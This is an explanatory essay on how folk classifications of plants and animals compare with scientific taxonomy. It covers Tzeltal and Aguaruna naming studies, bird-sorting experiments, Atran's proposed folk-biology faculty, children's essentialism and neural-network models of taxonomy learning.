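The index is a fair test of whether people's categories match those of biologists, but it doesn't measure how finely people classify. A people whose only category was "animal" would score a perfect 0, since biologists recognise the animal kingdom too. So the 92 per cent for Tzeltal animals doesn't mean that the Tzeltal distinguish 92 per cent of the species around them. To measure detail, Hunn later used a simpler ratio, the number of basic folk categories divided by the number of local species. A community with 65 categories for 100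 species scores 0.65.

When folk and scientific taxonomies disagree, the folk taxonomy is sometimes the more accurate one. Elders on the Columbia Plateau distinguished two roots, one a favourite food and the other of interest only to "groundhogs". The region's standard flora put both in a single species, but laboratory analysis later showed that they were two.

### Does the interview create the hierarchy?

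The anthropologist Roy Ellen, who worked with the Nuaulu of eastern Indonesia, thought that researchers' methods produced much of the order they reported. In *Ethnobiology, Cognition and the Structure of Prehension* (1986), Ellen points out that people seldom ask one another whether X is a kind of Y, or how many kinds of Y there are. An interviewer will end up with a hierarchy by repeatedly asking such questions, by having people draw tree diagrams, or by having them sort cards into piles and then split the piles. Researchers may then set aside groupings not based on an organism's form, which makes the result tidier still. Ellen's own field notes contained fragments and contradictions, and he regarded "the Nuaulu classification of animals" as something he had constructed from them.

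Boster illustrates the problem with an example he credits to Randall. Someone may tell an interviewer that a white pine is a kind of pine, a pine is a kind of evergreen, and an evergreen is a kind of tree, but it doesn't follow that the person has the whole structure in mind. The same person could say that humans eat chickens and chickens eat worms without having any concept of levels in a food chain.

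Some of the evidence for Berlin's scheme doesn't come from leading questions, although this point is not a direct reply from Berlin to Ellen.

In 1968 Berlin, Breedlove and Raven reported that Tzeltal speakers treat plants and animals as two separate classes, even though Tzeltal has no single word for "plant". The language's grammar supports their claim about animals. When Tzeltal speakers count things, they add a word that depends on what they are counting, and Hunn found that one such word, *koht*, is used for all animals except humans and for nothing else. Two-word names such as "black robin" also put one kind inside another, so this grouping comes from the language rather than from an anthropologist.

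People agree less about the broadest categories, such as "animal". Tzeltal has a word that can mean "animal", but only 8 of the 23 people in one of Hunn's surveys applied it to every animal except humans. Others used it more narrowly, often for something close to "mammal".

Ellen's objection is much less of a problem for the match with species. A fieldworker can show people a bird and ask what they call it, without presupposing any hierarchy. Hunn got his basic data this way. A Tzeltal speaker named an individual animal, and Hunn or another specialist identified its species. Hunn also didn't limit himself to fixed question frames.

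Hunn's summary is still tidier than any one person's knowledge. Most of his information came from six people, with supporting data from no more than seventy, and they often disagreed about names. He combined their answers into the system of an imaginary "omniscient informant", who knows whatever any local group consistently recognises. The five robins come from this combined system, and nobody Hunn spoke to distinguished all five. He thought anyone in the community could have done so with enough experience of the birds, which is plausible, but he didn't test it.

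Ellen accepted that taxonomy is one way of classifying available to everyone. He found that it fit Nuaulu categories of birds and reptiles quite well, and those of mammals, invertebrates and fungi less well. So a hierarchy of kinds is probably more than an artefact of interviews, but there is little reason to think that it organises everything people know about living things, or that its ranks are equally clear everywhere.

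### Trees, bats, cassowaries and mushrooms

Above the generic rank, folk categories often do not match biological groups. Trees, for example, do not form a single branch of evolution. A palm is more closely related to grass than to an oak, and an oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine. Yet many unrelated languages have a category like "tree". People can therefore agree on a category that does not correspond to any biological group.

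Hunn's explanation is that people form the two ranks differently. They recognise members of a generic such as "squirrel" by their overall similarity to one another, and would struggle to define the category. They recognise a tree by a few features, chiefly the form of its stem. The two methods can conflict. In Boster's example, people count the scrub oak as an oak but call it a shrub, even though they think of oaks in general as trees.

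Even related peoples classify bats differently. Ludwig's *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds* cites Scott Atran's finding that the Itza' Maya of Guatemala group bats with birds. The Tzeltal, who are also Maya, group them with neither birds nor mammals, while biologists classify them as mammals. The Itza' grouping is not a simple mistake, because bats and birds have far more in common than flight. Ludwig lists light bones, similar predators and a diet of fruit and insects, and both also spread seeds through the forest. Atran argues that the Itza' pay particular attention to such ecological relations, while Western classification has focused on internal structure.

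The Kalam of highland New Guinea don't count the cassowary, a large flightless bird with a bony crest, as a bird. According to the National Humanities Center's *The Nature and Culture of Birds*, the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer attributed this to the cassowary's place in Kalam social life, where it resembles an untrustworthy relative by marriage, rather than to its odd body. The essay suggests that the odd body may still help explain why people single it out. The Kalam recognise the cassowary as a distinct kind of animal, as biologists do, but disagree with them about what larger group it belongs to.

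Mushrooms are a harder case for Berlin because some of the mismatches are at the generic rank. Ludwig describes research on the Tzeltal, who divide larger fungi into fleshy ones that grow on the ground and those that grow on trees or rotting wood. Some of the most noticeable generics match a single scientific genus or family. Another, *k'aan chay*, combines chanterelles, milk caps and hedgehog mushrooms, which are scientifically a rather mixed group. The Tzeltal also have a catch-all class, *bol lu'*, for mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or unknown.

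People also tend to group small or inconspicuous organisms this loosely, and Hunn and Brown report that folk systems recognise small organisms less precisely than large ones. The Yucatec Maya have one loose term for small, dull flycatchers that may cover more than a dozen species. When Hunn pressed his Sahaptin teachers in the Columbia Basin to name the wild flowers covering the hills in spring, they told him that they were "just flowers". Usefulness can change the pattern, as it does for the Tzeltal, who distinguish 42 kinds of ants, bees and wasps but only 8 of butterflies and moths.

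There is good evidence that unrelated peoples recognise many of the same kinds of large and distinctive organisms at about the generic rank. This may be because of gaps between species or because of how people see them, which the next section discusses. The evidence for universal higher ranks is much weaker. Brown found that languages tend to name birds, fish and snakes as broad groups before they name mammals or "wugs", his term for worms and bugs. But he accepts that the last two groups are largely the animals left over from the others, divided by size. Randall and Hunn, in *Do Life-Forms Evolve or Do Uses for Life?*, doubted his proposed universals altogether.

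Boster's arithmetic suggests why people have so much choice about which higher-ranking groups to name. If they started with 512 generics and kept splitting each group in two until every generic stood alone, they would make 511 groups above the generic rank, counting the whole set. Languages typically name ten life forms at most, so peoples who saw the same resemblances could still name different groups. Someone who knew which birds lived in a New Guinea valley could guess that the cassowary had its own name there, but not whether people called it a bird.

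## Does that agreement come from nature's gaps or from human perception?

In 1949 the zoologist Ernst Mayr used New Guinea bird names to argue that species are real. A biologist named Burma had claimed that species are mental constructs, since lines of descent are continuous and any division of them is arbitrary. Mayr answered that villagers in the mountains of New Guinea recognised exactly the same units as museum ornithologists. He later wrote that the two groups agreed because both were dealing with gaps that exist in nature.

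Ludwig's *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification* traces how ethnobiologists took up this argument and then largely dropped it. In the 1960s and 1970s, many of them explained the match between folk categories and species by "objective discontinuities" in nature. Jared Diamond presented the Fore bird names largely as a replication of Mayr's finding, and in 1992 Brent Berlin still cited Mayr as the authority for the reality of species. This reasoning is close to circular, because Mayr had used villagers' names as evidence that species are real, and ethnobiologists then used the reality of species to explain villagers' names.

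In a classroom demonstration, Berlin would tip museum skins of Amazonian birds onto a table and ask a student to classify them. He reported that the student's piles always matched the groups recognised by ornithologists and by the Aguaruna and Huambisa, the peoples of northern Peru from whom the skins came. Berlin thought that everyone saw the same gaps between species. In 1981 the anthropologist Scott Atran instead attributed such agreement to people everywhere applying the same mental processes to similar material. He later pointed out that people also agree on groups such as bugs, hawks and thistles, which correspond to no scientific category, so gaps between species can't be the whole explanation.

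In *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, Wilson and Kemp (2024) call the world explanation, applied to living things, "world-centred" and the shared-learner explanation "human-centred". The psychologist Barbara Malt reviewed the psychological and anthropological evidence for each in 1995. Some of the most useful evidence comes from experiments with birds.

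### Sorting unfamiliar birds

In 1986 Boster, Berlin and O'Neill turned the classroom demonstration into a proper study. They laid bird specimens on long tables and asked Aguaruna and Huambisa people to name each one. People often disagreed, and the researchers used this disagreement to score how much the names for each pair of specimens overlapped, from 0 for no names in common to 1 for identical naming. If half the informants call a bird by one name and half by another, and they split between the same two names for a second bird, they probably find the two birds hard to tell apart.

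People tended to confuse birds that scientists class as close relatives. This match with scientific classification was stronger for non-passerines, such as hawks, toucans and woodpeckers, than for passerines, or songbirds, such as flycatchers, thrushes and tanagers. Passerines are the largest order of birds and the one that diversified most recently.

The Aguaruna and Huambisa knew these birds well and had names for them, so experience or language could have produced the agreement. Boster therefore ran a second study, published in 1987, with American undergraduates who had no training in zoology and didn't know South American birds. They sorted 15 of the passerine specimens and 15 of the non-passerines. Boster used a "successive pile sort", which produces a complete branching tree of the birds' resemblances. Fifteen birds can be arranged in about 213 trillion such trees, so people sorting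 at random would almost never produce similar ones. The students' trees agreed considerably with the judgements of the Aguaruna, the Huambisa and the scientists, and again the agreement was stronger for non-passerines.

Convention and shared needs don't easily explain this agreement. An American student has no name for a Peruvian tanager and nothing to gain from telling it apart from another tanager. But the students had the same kind of eyes as everybody else in the study, so their agreement alone doesn't show whether the categories come from nature's gaps or from human perception.

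The difference between the two sets of birds is more helpful. People agreed less about songbirds, which have had less time to diverge, than about hawks and toucans. If people imposed their own order on whatever they saw, they should have agreed equally well about both sets. Boster had chosen the two sets to have the same taxonomic structure, so the songbirds weren't harder simply because more of them belonged to the same genus. The 1986 study had already concluded that classifications are similar only to the extent that the natural order is clear. The world explanation predicts this pattern, and a version of the shared-learner explanation that ignores the birds themselves can't account for it.

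The comparison varies the birds but uses only human learners, so it can't show whether a differently built mind would find the same gaps equally clear. Everyone in these studies looked at dead specimens, so they couldn't use song to tell the birds apart. A machine that sorted birds by recordings of their voices might do better with songbirds than with hawks.

In a 1988 study, Boster found another sign of evolution's influence. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch had asked students in Berkeley to rate how typical various birds were of birds in general, and passerines seemed the most typical. The students had presumably never counted the species in each order, yet their ratings correlated more strongly with how many related species evolution has given a bird than with how common it was around them or how often books and papers mentioned it.

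### The same answer from different features

The anthropologist Roy D'Andrade objected that people in the sorting studies could agree about the birds while paying attention to different things. Boster illustrates this with three people who must each pick the odd one out from a gull, a jay and a cardinal.

| What the person looks at | Gull | Jay | Cardinal | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet | Webbed | Perching | Perching | Gull |
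| Beak | Long | Shorter | Shorter | Gull |
| Head | Smooth | Crested | Crested | Gull |

All three people choose the gull because the features are correlated. Suppose instead that one bird had the only webbed feet, a second the only long beak, and a third the only smooth head. The same three people would then give three different answers. If they agreed anyway, they would probably all be looking at the same feature.

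People can easily agree when features are correlated, because they can start with almost any feature and reach the same groups. Such agreement reveals little about human minds, but it supports the explanation that categories come from gaps in nature. A machine that could measure only feet would pick out the gull too. But if people rely on the same features, that suggests their agreement comes from shared human perception, because they might agree only as long as they all attend to what humans happen to notice.

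Boster and D'Andrade tested this in 1989 with a method they called "reverse numerical taxonomy". Numerical taxonomists measure specimens and compute a classification from the measurements. Boster and D'Andrade worked backwards, using each group's classifications and 16 measurements of size and colour to estimate how much weight the group had given each feature. The Aguaruna, the Huambisa, the students and the scientists all relied on the same features within each set of birds, but they used different features for passerines than for non-passerines.

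People's shared choice of features is evidence that they learn in a similar way. But they relied on different features for the two sets of birds, which makes it less clear that the choice is peculiarly human. If people had a built-in preference for colour, for example, they should have relied on colour both times. Boster and D'Andrade concluded that people select whichever features give the most informative classification of the birds in front of them. A machine that could take the same 16 measurements and had the same aim might well make the same switch.

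Any such analysis is also limited because the more closely two features are correlated, the harder it is to work out which one a person used. It would be impossible with the gull, the jay and the cardinal. All 16 measurements were sizes and colours, so a person who relied on beak shape might appear to rely on a measured size that tends to go with it.

### Do names follow form or ancestry?

Atran suggested a different test in 1993. Classical taxonomists grouped organisms largely by visible form, whereas modern ones try to reconstruct their ancestry. Atran reasoned that if folk categories match the classical groups better than those based on ancestry, the earlier match between folk and scientific taxonomy may show only that common sense influenced science.

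Wilson and Kemp have since made this comparison for birds in three unrelated languages: Anindilyakwa from northern Australia, Tlingit from south-east Alaska and Zapotec from southern Mexico. They compared each language's folk generics with two editions of the Clements checklist, a standard list of the world's birds. The 1974 edition is based mainly on form and behaviour, while the 2023 edition takes account of modern research on ancestry. Hunn's measure of dissimilarity gave nearly the same result for both. In Anindilyakwa, 55 of 77 categories matched a scientific group perfectly under either edition. In Tlingit, 76 of 86 did so under the 1974 edition and 74 under the 2023 edition. In Zapotec, 51 of 68 did so under the 1974 edition and 52 under the 2023 edition.

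Most of the names cover a single species, so they match both editions perfectly and can't show a difference between them. An exception is the Anindilyakwa name *yukwurrijija*, which covers the little eagle, the black falcon and two kites. The 1974 checklist put all four birds in one order, but the 2023 checklist doesn't, so the name fits the newer edition less well even though neither the birds nor the name has changed.

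In their second analysis, Wilson and Kemp examined what predicts whether two bird species have the same name. The first predictor was the distance between the species on each checklist, counted as the number of steps up the hierarchy to a group that contains both. The second was their distance on an evolutionary tree. The third was meant to represent how similar the birds look to people. Wilson and Kemp calculated it from 11 body measurements, including mass, beak length and depth, and leg and tail length.

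The table gives each model's score on the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra predictors. Lower scores are better, and researchers usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence for the lower-scoring model.

| Predictor of a shared name | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,427 | 986 | 2,853 |
| Evolutionary tree | 3,085 | 686 | 2,060 |
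| Body measurements | 2,984 | 609 | 1,938 |
| 2023 checklist | 2,774 | 528 | 1,604 |
| 1974 checklist | 2,678 | 485 | 1,593 |
| 1974 checklist and body measurements | 2,396 | 439 | 1,478 |

The 1974 checklist predicts names better than the 2023 one in all three languages, and both do much better than the evolutionary tree. Adding body measurements to the 1974 checklist improves the prediction further. The little eagle and the whistling kite share the name *yukwurrijija*, but the 1974 checklist puts them in different families. The model's estimated chance that they share a name rises from 0.39 with the checklist alone to 0.66 with their measurements added. A later preprint, also called *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, extends the work to seven languages and reports the same pattern.

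The scores probably exaggerate the advantage of the older checklist. The 190 species in the Anindilyakwa data make 17,955 pairs, but each species appears in 189 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. Large categories also have much more influence on the scores, since a name that covers ten species contributes 45 pairs with a shared name, while a name that covers one species contributes none. This may be why the older checklist leads clearly when Wilson and Kemp count pairs but barely leads when they count categories. The gap between the checklists and the evolutionary tree is much wider, and the tree does worse than even the body measurements.

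Wilson and Kemp think the human-centred view explains these results better. They argue that Linnaeus and later taxonomists had the same eyes as everyone else, and that scientific categories matched folk categories less closely as scientists turned to features that nobody can see. They are right that this weakens an old argument for the world explanation. If taxonomists used to sort birds mainly by looking at them, their agreement with villagers was partly agreement between two groups of human observers, so it was a much less independent check than Mayr supposed.

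But Wilson and Kemp's measure of perception is made up of physical measurements, such as beak length, which are facts about the world just as a bird's ancestry is. A robot with callipers and scales but no eyes could take all 11 measurements, and its distances would predict Anindilyakwa names better than the evolutionary tree does. They defend the measure by pointing out that the features of species are correlated, so two observers can attend to different features and still reach nearly the same judgement of similarity. D'Andrade made the same point about the gull, and it counts against Wilson and Kemp's conclusion. If almost any sensible selection of features yields the same similarities, it can't matter much whether the observer is human.

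The study separates form from ancestry more clearly than it separates the world from the perceiver. Form and ancestry usually go together, as in emus and cassowaries, which look alike because they are related. Quails and buttonquails look alike but aren't closely related, and in such cases names tend to follow form. Human biology helps explain this, since people can see a bird's shape but not its DNA. But a robot with an ordinary camera can't see DNA either, so it might also favour form. To show that something specifically human influences the names, researchers would have to ask people which birds look alike, then check whether names follow their answers where those differ from the measurements. Colour would be a good test, because it matters to folk classification and isn't among the 11 measurements.

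### Kinds too small to name

Body size gives clearer evidence of the human observer's influence, because Hunn's ratio of folk categories to local species is lower for smaller organisms. According to Hunn and Brown, English and Zapotec both lack names for the great majority of beetles. Yet two beetle species may be as distinct as two deer species, never interbreeding and differing in dozens of ways. If gaps in nature were enough to produce names, a forest people should have far more names for beetles than for mammals.

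The agreement depends partly on people being large animals who notice things of roughly their own scale, which nature's gaps alone don't account for. Usefulness also affects what people name, which is why the Tzeltal have so many names for small bees and wasps. But what is useful also depends on the creature using it.

Some gaps are hard for people to see even in larger animals. The Koyukon of interior Alaska know their local birds intimately, but they don't distinguish the greater scaup from the lesser scaup, two very similar ducks. Naming can also be patchier than the classic studies suggest. Arcilla, Salazar Samecash and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Bird's Name?*, recorded 427 bird species with members of ten Aguaruna communities and found unique Aguaruna names for 161 of them, about 38 per cent. Earlier work had suggested that most of the birds present had a unique name.

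These limits mostly make an observer miss categories, which is a milder difference than having categories that conflict with ours. An observer the size of an ant could list many mites and hardly any mammals, and every category on its list could still be compatible with every category on ours. The two lists would describe different parts of the same order, with very little overlap. So even if all human categories correspond to real gaps in nature, we can't assume that a differently built mind would have names for the same ones.

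### Several real groupings

Berlin believed there is one most natural way to group the plants and animals of any place. Biologists no longer agree on one. Mayr defined a species by whether its members interbreed, but a palaeontologist can't check this in fossils, and many microbes don't reproduce sexually. Other definitions suit other purposes and sometimes give different results. Ludwig mentions a 2011 revision of the hoofed mammals that doubled the number of species in the cattle and antelope family by using a definition based on ancestry.

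Ludwig doesn't conclude that classification is arbitrary. He borrows the philosopher Matthew Slater's idea of a "stable property cluster", a group of properties where finding some of them in a thing is a reliable sign that the others are there too. Ludwig's main example is the jaguar. The Itza' Maya might recognise jaguars by their appearance, behaviour and place in the forest, while a zoologist would add their genes and ancestry. Ludwig then imagines someone who cares only about how likely an animal is to attack and what to do if it approaches. This person shares no criteria with the zoologist but still ends up with a category that contains all and only jaguars.

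The jaguar example is a reply to sceptics who think that people agree only because they have similar interests. Two stamp collectors who sort by country and date will produce similar albums, and a third who sorts by colour won't. A jaguar's properties, unlike a stamp's, occur together, so an observer can start with almost any of them and arrive at the same animal. The gull example made the same point with far fewer features. This clustering is the best reason the world explanation offers for expecting a differently built mind to agree with us. But the observer who cares only about danger is imaginary, and the real people who recognise jaguars share many criteria, starting with what a jaguar looks like.

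Clusters can also overlap or compete. Bats share one large set of properties with birds, because both are built for flight, and another with mammals, because of common descent. Zoologists may know about the first cluster and still consider it irrelevant to taxonomy. Ludwig therefore holds that convergence also requires the cluster to matter to the different groups of people who encounter it. He adapts a term from the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall, who calls a category a "bottleneck" if it serves a wide range of agents with different aims and abilities. The category "jaguar" is a plausible bottleneck for anything that has to deal with large animals in a Central American forest. A category that groups bats with birds is a bottleneck only for agents who care more about how animals live than about their ancestry.

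Other clusters of properties occur together only in one place. The Tzeltal have a category of mushrooms, *tsa' wakax*, that matches no scientific group. Its members are small, brownish and inedible, and they appear in grassland between June and October. In the highlands of Chiapas, a few of these properties may be enough to predict the rest, but Ludwig expects such predictions to fail elsewhere. A machine that learned about mushrooms only from highland Chiapas would have good reason to form the category, but an identical machine with worldwide data probably would not.

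## Are people born with a special way of thinking about living things?

In *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, Atran (1998) proposes that humans are born with a mental faculty for thinking about plants and animals, and so expect living things to come in certain kinds before they know much about any of them. If so, people may sort birds alike partly because they share this faculty, and not only because they see the same birds with the same kind of eyes. This is a shared-learner explanation, but it concerns how people think rather than what they see, so a machine with excellent vision could still lack the faculty.

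### Kinds, essences and ranks

On this view, people everywhere assume that each plant or animal belongs to exactly one species-like group, such as oak, robin or dog. These groups are roughly Berlin's folk generics, but Atran calls them *generic species* because in any one place a genus often has only one species. Atran reports in *Modular and cultural factors in biological understanding* (2002) that rural Michigan students use 40 basic mammal names, 30 of which each refer to a single species. Of those 30 species, 21 are the only local members of their genus.

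People also assume that each generic species has a hidden nature, or *essence*, which causes its typical appearance and behaviour. They think that a purring, three-legged albino tiger cub is still by nature a large, striped, four-legged animal that roars. By contrast, nobody thinks that a beanbag chair is missing its legs, although most chairs have four.

Finally, people arrange generic species in the ranks of a folk taxonomy, which Atran distinguishes from a mere hierarchy. Chairs are furniture and cars are vehicles, but people conclude nothing from "chair" and "car" both being one level below those broader categories. Termites, pigs and lemon trees have little in common, yet people treat all three as belonging to the same rank and expect that rank to be the most informative about biology.

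Atran calls the faculty a *module*, but he uses the word more loosely than the philosopher Jerry Fodor did. Fodor's modules are closed systems with exclusive access to the representations they produce. Atran gives his modules "preferential rather than proprietary access", so the one for living things can exchange information with those for physical objects and for other minds. He admits he can only speculate about which sights activate the module for living things.

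In *The Native Mind*, Atran and his long-standing collaborator, the psychologist Douglas Medin, describe folk biology as the joint product of an evolved module, the local plants and animals, and culture, rather than something fixed by genes. They compare the module to mountains that channel scattered rain into one river basin, because people meet different dogs but end up with much the same concept of a dog. They also say that none of their central claims depends on whether people think this way only about living things. This is a large concession, because if people think about other things in the same way, it is unclear why the module should count as one for living things in particular.

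### Would a calf that grew up with pigs moo?

In 1991 the psychologists Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman told American four-year-olds about a newborn calf that went to live with pigs. The children expected it to moo and to have a straight tail when it grew up. But they had seen a drawing of the calf and heard that it was a cow, so they may only have been repeating what they knew about cows.

In *Folkbiology Doesn’t Come from Folkpsychology*, Atran, Medin and colleagues (2001) avoided this problem in a study of 48 children and 24 adults in Yukatek Maya villages in Mexico. In one story, a cow died just after giving birth, and pigs raised her baby. Without seeing the baby or being told what it was, participants had to say whether it would moo or oink, and whether its tail would be straight or curly. They also heard about invented traits that they couldn't have learned before, such as a heart that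 gets flatter or rounder during sleep. Half heard that cows had one version of a trait and pigs the other, and the other half heard the reverse.

The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured the birth parent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The last column is for a follow-up story in which a doctor replaces all the baby's blood with blood like that of the animal that raised it.

| Age | Familiar traits | Invented traits | Kind of animal | Kind after new blood |
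|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 69 | 65 | 56 |
| 6 to 7 | 97 | 83 | 99 | 79 |
| Adults | 98 | 92 | 97 | 88 |

When the researchers asked which animals the baby had eaten with, even the youngest children chose the birth parent's kind only 6 per cent of the time, so the participants weren't just choosing the birth parent every time.

The invented traits matter most, because the children must have been applying a general rule about birth. However, the youngest children did not do significantly better than chance when asked what kind of animal the baby had become. Yukatek has no direct word for "kind", and the borrowed Spanish word may have confused them. The children could also have learned the rule about birth from experience, since a four-year-old in the village has seen many animals with their young and could have noticed that the young take after their mothers.

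The psychologist Susan Carey doubts that young children understand biology separately from psychology. She found that children in Boston generalised more readily from people to bugs than from bees to bugs, as if they understood animals by analogy with humans. The Yukatek results don't fit this. When Yukatek four- and five-year-olds learned that dogs had an unfamiliar substance inside them, they extended it to other mammals 89 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they learned it about people. Atran and colleagues suggest that city children reason from people because they know few other animals well. They cite Inagaki's finding that kindergarten children who had raised goldfish were more likely than others to reason about a frog by analogy with goldfish. These findings undermine Carey's claim that children's understanding of biology develops out of their understanding of psychology,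 but they also show that experience strongly influences how children reason about animals.

Culture affects what children think an essence is. Waxman, Medin and Ross, in *Folkbiological reasoning from a cross-cultural developmental perspective*, told stories about adopted animals in four American communities: the Menominee of rural Wisconsin, their European American neighbours, and one urban and one suburban community in Illinois. In all four, adults and children from the age of four tended to expect the animal to take after its birth parent. But Menominee children were more likely than the others to think that new blood could change an animal's kind. Membership of the Menominee tribe depends on "blood quantum", a measure of ancestry. It affects how much a family may hunt and fish and whether it pays school fees, so children hear a lot about blood. In an earlier study in Brazil, city children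 also thought that new blood could change an animal's kind, although adults there did not.

Waxman and colleagues conclude that children start with a "placeholder", a belief that some essence exists, and learn what it might be from the talk around them. That fits Atran's proposal, but a general learner could produce the same pattern, because young animals resemble their birth parents in every community, while some communities talk about blood much more than others.

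### Drawing conclusions about unfamiliar trees

Atran thinks experience can't explain the evidence from experiments with the Itza' Maya of Guatemala and people raised in Michigan. He reports a representative set with 12 Itza' and 21 Americans, and Coley, Medin and Atran published fuller results in 1997. The Itza' were between 50 and 80 years old and knew their forest intimately.

Each person answered more than 50 questions. In each one, they were told that every member of some group had a property, then asked whether all, a few or none of the members of a larger group had it too. For example, if all black vultures could catch a blood disease called eta, could all other birds catch it? The Michigan questions also covered unnamed proteins and enzymes, so that people had to reason from the categories instead of recalling facts.

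Both groups became much less willing to generalise above about the same rank. For example, they were about as willing to reason from white oaks to all oaks as from swamp white oaks to all white oaks, but much less willing to reason from oaks to all trees or from trees to all plants. This preference was relative, since the Itza' extended a property from a folk specific to its whole generic species, such as from red squirrels to all squirrels, in 49 per cent of their answers.

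The American result is surprising because Americans know so little at this rank. On a nature walk in the 1997 study, students called 75 per cent of the species they saw simply "tree". In *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, Atran, Medin and Ross (2004) quote an honours student who knew about angiosperms and gametophytes but couldn't think of any plants that weren't trees.

Atran argues that similarity alone can't account for these answers. If people generalised at the level where things seemed most alike to them, the Itza' should prefer generic species, which they easily tell apart. Americans should prefer "tree", because they recognise trees but often can't distinguish a beech from an elm. But Americans also prefer generic species. Although the gaps between species are about as clear in Michigan as in Guatemala, Americans can't be relying on gaps they don't notice. Atran concludes that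 humans expect the important biological facts to hold at the level of generic species, whether or not they can recognise those species.

The argument rules out that people learn the categories by looking at trees and grouping those that seem alike, but not that they learn them from other people. A name like "white oak" hints that the tree is a variety of something more basic. Atran replies that Americans gave the same pattern of answers for toy poodles, poodles and dogs, whose names give no such hint. But Americans know dogs well, so experience could explain those answers even if language explains their answers about oaks.

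Names have a strong effect on children's reasoning. In the 2025 review *Childhood Essentialism*, Gelman describes an experiment in which children learn one fact about a flamingo and another about a bat. They are then asked which fact is true of a blackbird that looks more like the bat. After hearing an adult call the flamingo and the blackbird "birds", they choose the fact about the flamingo. When children have to form the categories themselves, they more often go by superficial features such as shape.

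Atran accepts that people can learn from language which words to treat as generic species, but denies that they can learn from it to expect generic species to be informative. A general learner might get that expectation from familiar cases. Someone who has found that dogs are much like other dogs inside, cats like other cats, and horses like other horses could reasonably expect the same of oaks after hearing people talk about them as a kind. The learner would have to apply a lesson about animals to plants, but would not have to be born with the expectation.

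### How a general learner could find a taxonomy

Several psychologists have built general-purpose learning programs that discover taxonomies in data. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained an artificial neural network to predict the properties of plants and animals. Its internal representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one kind from another. In 2008 Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum described a program that compares different ways of organising data, such as a line, a ring or a tree, and selects the one that best balances fit and simplicity. It selected a tree for animals but a line for the voting records of US Supreme Court judges. Kemp and Tenenbaum had to include trees among the options, but they did not have to specify a tree for animals.

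*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains why networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones. It analyses a *deep linear network*, which has a middle layer between its input and output and only multiplies and adds. The input identifies an item and the output predicts its properties. After each example, the network slightly adjusts its connections to reduce its error.

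A simplified example with four animals shows what happens. A 1 means that the animal has the property.

| Property | Robin | Canary | Salmon | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feathers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gills | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red breast | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow body | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pink flesh | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Speckled skin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

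Suppose this table is the network's *input-output correlation matrix*, which records how strongly each animal goes with each property. A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into separate patterns. Here one pattern is what all four animals have in common, and the other three contrast birds with fish, robin with canary, and salmon with trout. Each pattern has a *singular value* that measures its strength.

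To calculate the singular value for birds versus fish, give each bird a score of ½ and each fish −½, so that the squares of the scores add up to 1. Then, for each property, add the scores of the animals that have it. The total is 1 for feathers and for wings, −1 for gills and for fins, 0 for moving, and ½ or −½ for each of the four properties that only one animal has. The squares of these totals add up to 5, so the singular value is the square root of 5, or about 2.24.

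For robin versus canary, the scores are 1/√2 and −1/√2, with 0 for the fish. Feathers and wings cancel out, so only the red breast and the yellow body contribute, and the singular value is 1. The broader contrast is stronger because more properties vary with it.

Saxe and colleagues prove that the deep network learns a pattern with singular value *s* in a time of about

(τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples, and ε is the tiny strength at which every pattern starts. A shallow network, which has no middle layer, takes about τ ln(s/ε). If ε is 0.01, the times in units of τ are:

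| Pattern | Singular value | Deep network | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four animals | 3 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Birds versus fish | 2.24 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Robin versus canary | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Salmon versus trout | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The deep network learns to separate birds from fish in about half the time it takes to separate the robin from the canary. The shallow network ends up with the same knowledge but learns all the patterns at nearly the same time. The deep network also makes temporary mistakes. Its prediction that the canary has a red breast rises to about 0.36, because one bird in the table has one, and then falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

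Nothing in this network is specific to living things. Two copies that start with different small random connections will use their middle layers differently, but they will learn to treat the same animals as similar. The network can also find a category when no one has specified which features define it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and moderate noise, it can pick out a group of 40 items that tend to share 40 features.

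### What the networks leave out

The network learns a hierarchy only if its data contain one, and the researcher chooses which properties the data include. If the data listed only colours, the network might group a canary with a yellow fish. Rogers and McClelland's network also learned from properties that people had selected. These models show that a learner can find a taxonomy without a special faculty, but they don't show that it would pick out the same properties as people do.

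They also explain Atran's evidence less well than the order in which children learn distinctions. In an ordinary hierarchy, the broadest distinction has the largest singular value, but people prefer to generalise from a middle rank. Saxe and colleagues show that a middle rank can have the advantage if its categories differ sharply enough from one another, and living things may meet this condition. Atran and colleagues found that folk and scientific taxonomies had an average correlation of 0.75 at the generic-species level, but only about 0.5 when the comparison included higher levels, which suggests that nature's divisions are clearest at the generic-species level. But clear divisions in nature can't directly explain the answers of Americans who have hardly looked at the species in question.

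The four-animal network also contains nothing about birth or hidden causes, so it has no basis for predicting whether a calf that grew up with pigs will moo. A general learner could presumably find the answer if its data recorded which animals gave birth to which, and which raised them, but Saxe and colleagues did not show this.

But essentialism isn't confined to plants and animals. Gelman reports that children also attribute essences to gold, gender and, in some places, race or religion. In Northern Ireland, children aged 8 to 10 tended to treat being Catholic or Protestant this way, mainly if they went to religiously segregated schools. Atran regards racial thinking as a misapplication of the faculty for thinking about living things, but it could equally come from a general habit of looking for hidden causes.

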